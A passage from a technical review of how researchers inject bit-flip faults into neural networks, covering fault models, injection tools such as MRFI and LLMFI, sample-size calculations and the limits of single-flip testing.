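Studies also often choose a pattern so that their results can be compared with earlier work. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to test networks with fewer injections, and they used only single bit flips because the methods they wanted to improve on had done the same. They acknowledge that real faults may flip several bits or cluster in space, but say that modelling this would require detailed knowledge of the hardware.

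In *AFarePart*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2025) used one fault model for both soft errors and attacks. Their method divides a network's layers between two kinds of chip so that faults do less harm. They consider attacks by voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses, which they say often target critical layers, but their simulation flips each of the lowest four bits of a 16-bit number independently, with a probability of 10% to 40%.

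At 20%, about 59% of the numbers would change, but none by more than 15 of the 65,536 steps that 16 bits can represent. The result is slight, widespread noise. A particle strike would instead flip a few bits in one place, including high-order ones, and an attacker would choose the high-order bits. The paper argues that low-order faults are especially common in low-power devices because of low voltage and limited error correction. Those conditions would affect high-order bits too, unless the hardware protects them better.

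The same five researchers later narrowed their claim in *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026), which excludes deliberate attacks and tests flips in low-order, high-order, sign and random bits. The experiments still select each number independently of its neighbours and flip exactly one bit in each. The reported average accuracy gain of 9.81 percentage points therefore applies to scattered faults, and clustered faults might give a different result.

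Other recent papers also state the limits of their fault models. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies random hardware faults, not bit flips aimed at particular weights. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a privacy study, connects accidental faults with attacks but cautions that this connection doesn't imply an attacker could control every kind of fault equally well.

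### The same fault as an accident or an attack

A single set of injections can serve both purposes if researchers analyse the results in two ways. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Blindness*, did this for hardware malware detectors, small classifiers that use a processor's activity counters to detect signs of malicious programs. Most of these detectors are not neural networks, but the same reasoning applies to neural networks. The team simulated one fault at a time, either flipping a stored bit or forcing an individual decision to a fixed result.

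If an attacker causes the faults, the team measures the attacker's cost by the number of faults needed. If they come from manufacturing defects or ageing, the share of "silent" faults matters more, because it shows how much of the detector can break without any visible change in its overall performance. Two of the detectors gave very different results:

| | Decision tree | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|
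| Places where a fault can occur | 3,910 | 25 |
| Faults that let through at least 5 points more malware | 3.9% | 28% |
| Silent faults | 51.5% | 0% |
| Malware still detected after the worst single fault | 36.9% | 0% |

Which detector is safer depends on whether the concern is attacks or accidents. An attacker who can cause one fault but can't choose its place succeeds about seven times as often against the linear detector as against the tree. For accidents, the number of places where a fault is critical also matters, and the tree has about 154 of these compared with seven in the linear detector. If every place were equally likely to develop a defect, the tree would be about 22 times as likely to suffer a critical one. The real ratio would be different because some places take up more of the chip than others.

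The average also doesn't show how much damage a single fault can do. Only 3.9% of faults in the tree were critical, but the worst reduced the share of malware detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues therefore chose which parts to protect based on the worst fault in each part. They calculated that protecting 16 of the tree's 115 parts would cut the largest possible loss from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points, provided the protection always works.

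### What injection tools allow

The choice of pattern also depends on the software. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues review the main options in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers can change values in a software model of the network, simulate faults in a detailed hardware design, alter a program while it runs on a real chip, or put the chip in a particle beam. Software injection is fast and doesn't require a particular chip, but is the least realistic. Detailed hardware simulation can take tens to thousands of times as long as running the network normally.

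Huang and colleagues ran their experiments with LLMFI, a software tool that injects faults into language models. The user chooses whether to corrupt a weight or a computed value, which bit to flip, and where to inject the fault, from a whole block of layers down to one part of a layer. The user can also set when the fault occurs, such as while the model reads the prompt or at a particular step of the answer. LLMFI adds about 10% to 15% to the running time.

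*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general tool that separates where a fault occurs from what it does. A "selector" picks the positions, and an "error model" changes the values there, for example by flipping a bit or setting the value to zero. Users can study faults by bit, single value, channel or layer, and can set either a fixed number of faults or a bit error rate.

At low bit error rates, a tool that rounds the expected number of flips may never inject a fault. If 400,000 bits each flip with a probability of one in a million, the expected number is 0.4, which rounds to zero. MRFI can instead draw the number from a Poisson distribution, which gives at least one flip in about 33% of trials.

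Injecting clustered faults usually takes extra work. Of the earlier tools that *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) compared with its own injector, only enpheeph could target several chosen bits at once. MRFI lets users write their own selectors, so they could add bursts or a measured error map, but they would have to supply the physical layout because a software model doesn't contain it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues checked MRFI's results against Saca-FI, which simulates the hardware of a systolic array in more detail. In tests on the image classifier VGG-16 with FP32 values, flips in high exponent bits caused most wrong answers in both tools, and accuracy fell similarly as the number of flips grew. They attribute the remaining differences mainly to the order in which the hardware moves and processes data, which MRFI doesn't model. The comparison supports using MRFI for such flips, but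 it didn't include clustered flips, and Saca-FI is itself a simulator.

MRFI also records how far an error spreads, but spread is a poor measure of harm. One flip in the first layer of VGG-11 changed nearly every value in the last layers. But average accuracy over 10,000 images stayed at 76.49% when the flip was in a computed value, and fell only to 76.34% when it was in a weight.

Software injection leaves out some faults. Kučerák and colleagues point out that flipping weights in a simulation can't reproduce a fault that sends the program to the wrong instruction, or a pulse that corrupts whatever data is moving through the chip.

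### How many trials a random test needs

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical, so researchers test a random sample. Ruospo and colleagues use a standard formula for its size:

n = N / [1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))]

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the share of faults that cause a failure. Since p is unknown before the test, they set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For 8 million bits, with one possible flip per bit and a margin of one percentage point:

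n = 8,000,000 / [1 + 0.0001 × 7,999,999 / 0.9604] ≈ 9,592

The number of trials needed hardly depends on the size of the network. A layer with 27,648 possible faults needs 7,128 trials, one with 205 million needs 9,604, and larger layers need no more than that. But halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the number of trials for a large layer.

Sampling faults instead of testing them all saves a great deal of time. Ruospo and colleagues tested each fault in a small digit-reading network on 37 images, at about 47 milliseconds per image. At that speed, testing the sample of 9,604 faults in the largest layer would take 4.6 hours, while testing all 205 million would take over 11 years.

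A margin of one percentage point is less useful when failures are rare. If 0.1% of flips cause a failure, 9,592 trials would produce about ten failures. The 95% margin would then be about 0.06 percentage points, which is much smaller than planned but still more than half the failure rate.

Sampling some groups of faults more heavily can reduce the number of trials. Bires and colleagues used the fact that flipping the same bit changes some floating-point values far more than others. They divide the values in each layer into groups and give each group a number of trials in proportion to

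W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the group's share of the values and r is a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful a flip there is likely to be. Suppose one group holds 90% of the values with a score of 0.01, and another holds 10% with a score of 0.5. The small group receives 36% of the trials. Each group's result then counts according to its true share, so the heavier sampling doesn't distort the total. This method needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier statistical method, with average reductions of 44.9 times for computed values and 11.2 times for weights.

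### Why clustered flips count as one event

The sample-size formula assumes that each trial gives independent information. Flips from one event often don't, because they may hit equally sensitive weights or the same word. If a test injects 9,592 flips in bursts of 16, it contains only about 600 independent events. In the extreme case where the flips in a burst always do equal damage, the margin of error is 4 points instead of 1. For bursts of m flips whose damages have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is

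effective trials = flips / [1 + (m − 1)r]

The denominator is the factor by which clustering raises the variance. To keep a one-point margin in the extreme case, researchers would need about 9,600 bursts, or over 150,000 flips.

A similar mistake can occur without any clusters. Geissler and colleagues tested each of 500 weight faults on 1,000 images, which gives 500,000 results but only 500 independent faults. If all nine bit positions were equally likely, about 56 of these faults hit the highest exponent bit, which caused nearly all the errors. Chance variation in that number alone would give the 1.8% figure a standard error of about 0.2 points, twice the reported uncertainty of 0.1 points. The estimate may therefore be less precise than it appears, unless they balanced the faults across bit positions.

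### What random sampling misses

A random sample can estimate an average well and still miss the worst faults. Suppose that 100 of the 8 million bits would ruin the network if flipped. A test of 9,592 random flips has only about an 11% chance of hitting one of them. If the test produces no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/9,592, or 0.03%, which still allows for about 2,500 damaging bits.

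Harmful combinations of bit flips are even harder to find. Eight million bits form about 32 trillion pairs, but the formula requires only 9,604 trials to estimate the average effect of flipping a pair. Those trials would almost certainly miss any particular harmful pair. A low average failure rate under random faults is therefore no evidence that an attacker would need many flips.

Weng and colleagues flipped every weight bit, one at a time, in four small networks to measure what sampling misses. Three were designed to compress data from a particle detector at CERN, and the fourth classified small photographs. An existing statistical method failed to identify 35% of the sensitive bits in the largest CERN network and 76% in the photograph classifier.

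This criticism is partly unfair, because the statistical method was designed to estimate a failure rate from a sample, not to find every sensitive bit. About 83% of the bits in the photograph classifier were sensitive, and the method missed so many of them because it didn't sample them.

To find sensitive bits sooner, the team ranked them by bit position and by the Hessian, a measure of how sharply the network's loss curves as a weight changes. With this ranking, the team found the most damaging 1% of sensitive bits in the medium-sized CERN network after flipping about 18% of all bits, compared with about 41% for BinFI, an earlier method based on binary search. Because the team deliberately tested harmful bits first, the failure rate in early trials would greatly overstate the risk from accidents.

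### The dispute over simple models

Single random flips take little computation to test, are easy to repeat, and can be tested before anyone has chosen the hardware. These tests can also show which bits need protection against larger faults. Weng and colleagues protected every bit of the medium CERN network that was sensitive to a single flip, 63.5% of the total. When they then flipped several bits at once, the protection prevented all the errors. That network has only 12,720 weight bits, though. In a larger network, some flips that are harmless alone may do damage together, as the backup attention heads in GPT-2 suggest.

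Ruospo and colleagues are more critical, although their own experiments corrupted one bit at a time. They argue that single faults in stored weights matter only if the memory lacks error correction, and that multiple faults, which error correction may not repair, are becoming more common as chips shrink. They also object to tests that raise the bit error rate or corrupt a set share of bits in a set share of weights, because several faults can be arranged in practically unlimited ways and there is no statistical rule for choosing among them. The results of such tests may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, with no connection to the real failure rate.

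More realistic patterns have their own drawback, as they may not apply to other systems. The error shapes that Bolchini and colleagues found depended on the method used to compute a convolution. Ruospo and colleagues say such patterns can't be generalised because they depend on the hardware and on how it schedules the work. They add that even updating a network's weights could change the results, so a realistic test may soon be out of date.

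The criticism applies most strongly to studies that present the result of a simple fault model as a real failure rate. The margin of error covers only sampling error, not the difference between injected faults and real ones. No number of extra single-flip trials would have revealed the additional harm that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found with a broader mix of faults.

Simple models are safer for comparing designs, but only if clustering affects the designs in the same way. That is probably true of two number formats without error correction, but it may not be true of two error correction methods. In Ma and Bloom's tests, whether SECDED or the repair method lasted longer depended on the share of strikes that flipped several bits. A study that tested only one share could have recommended the wrong method for other shares.
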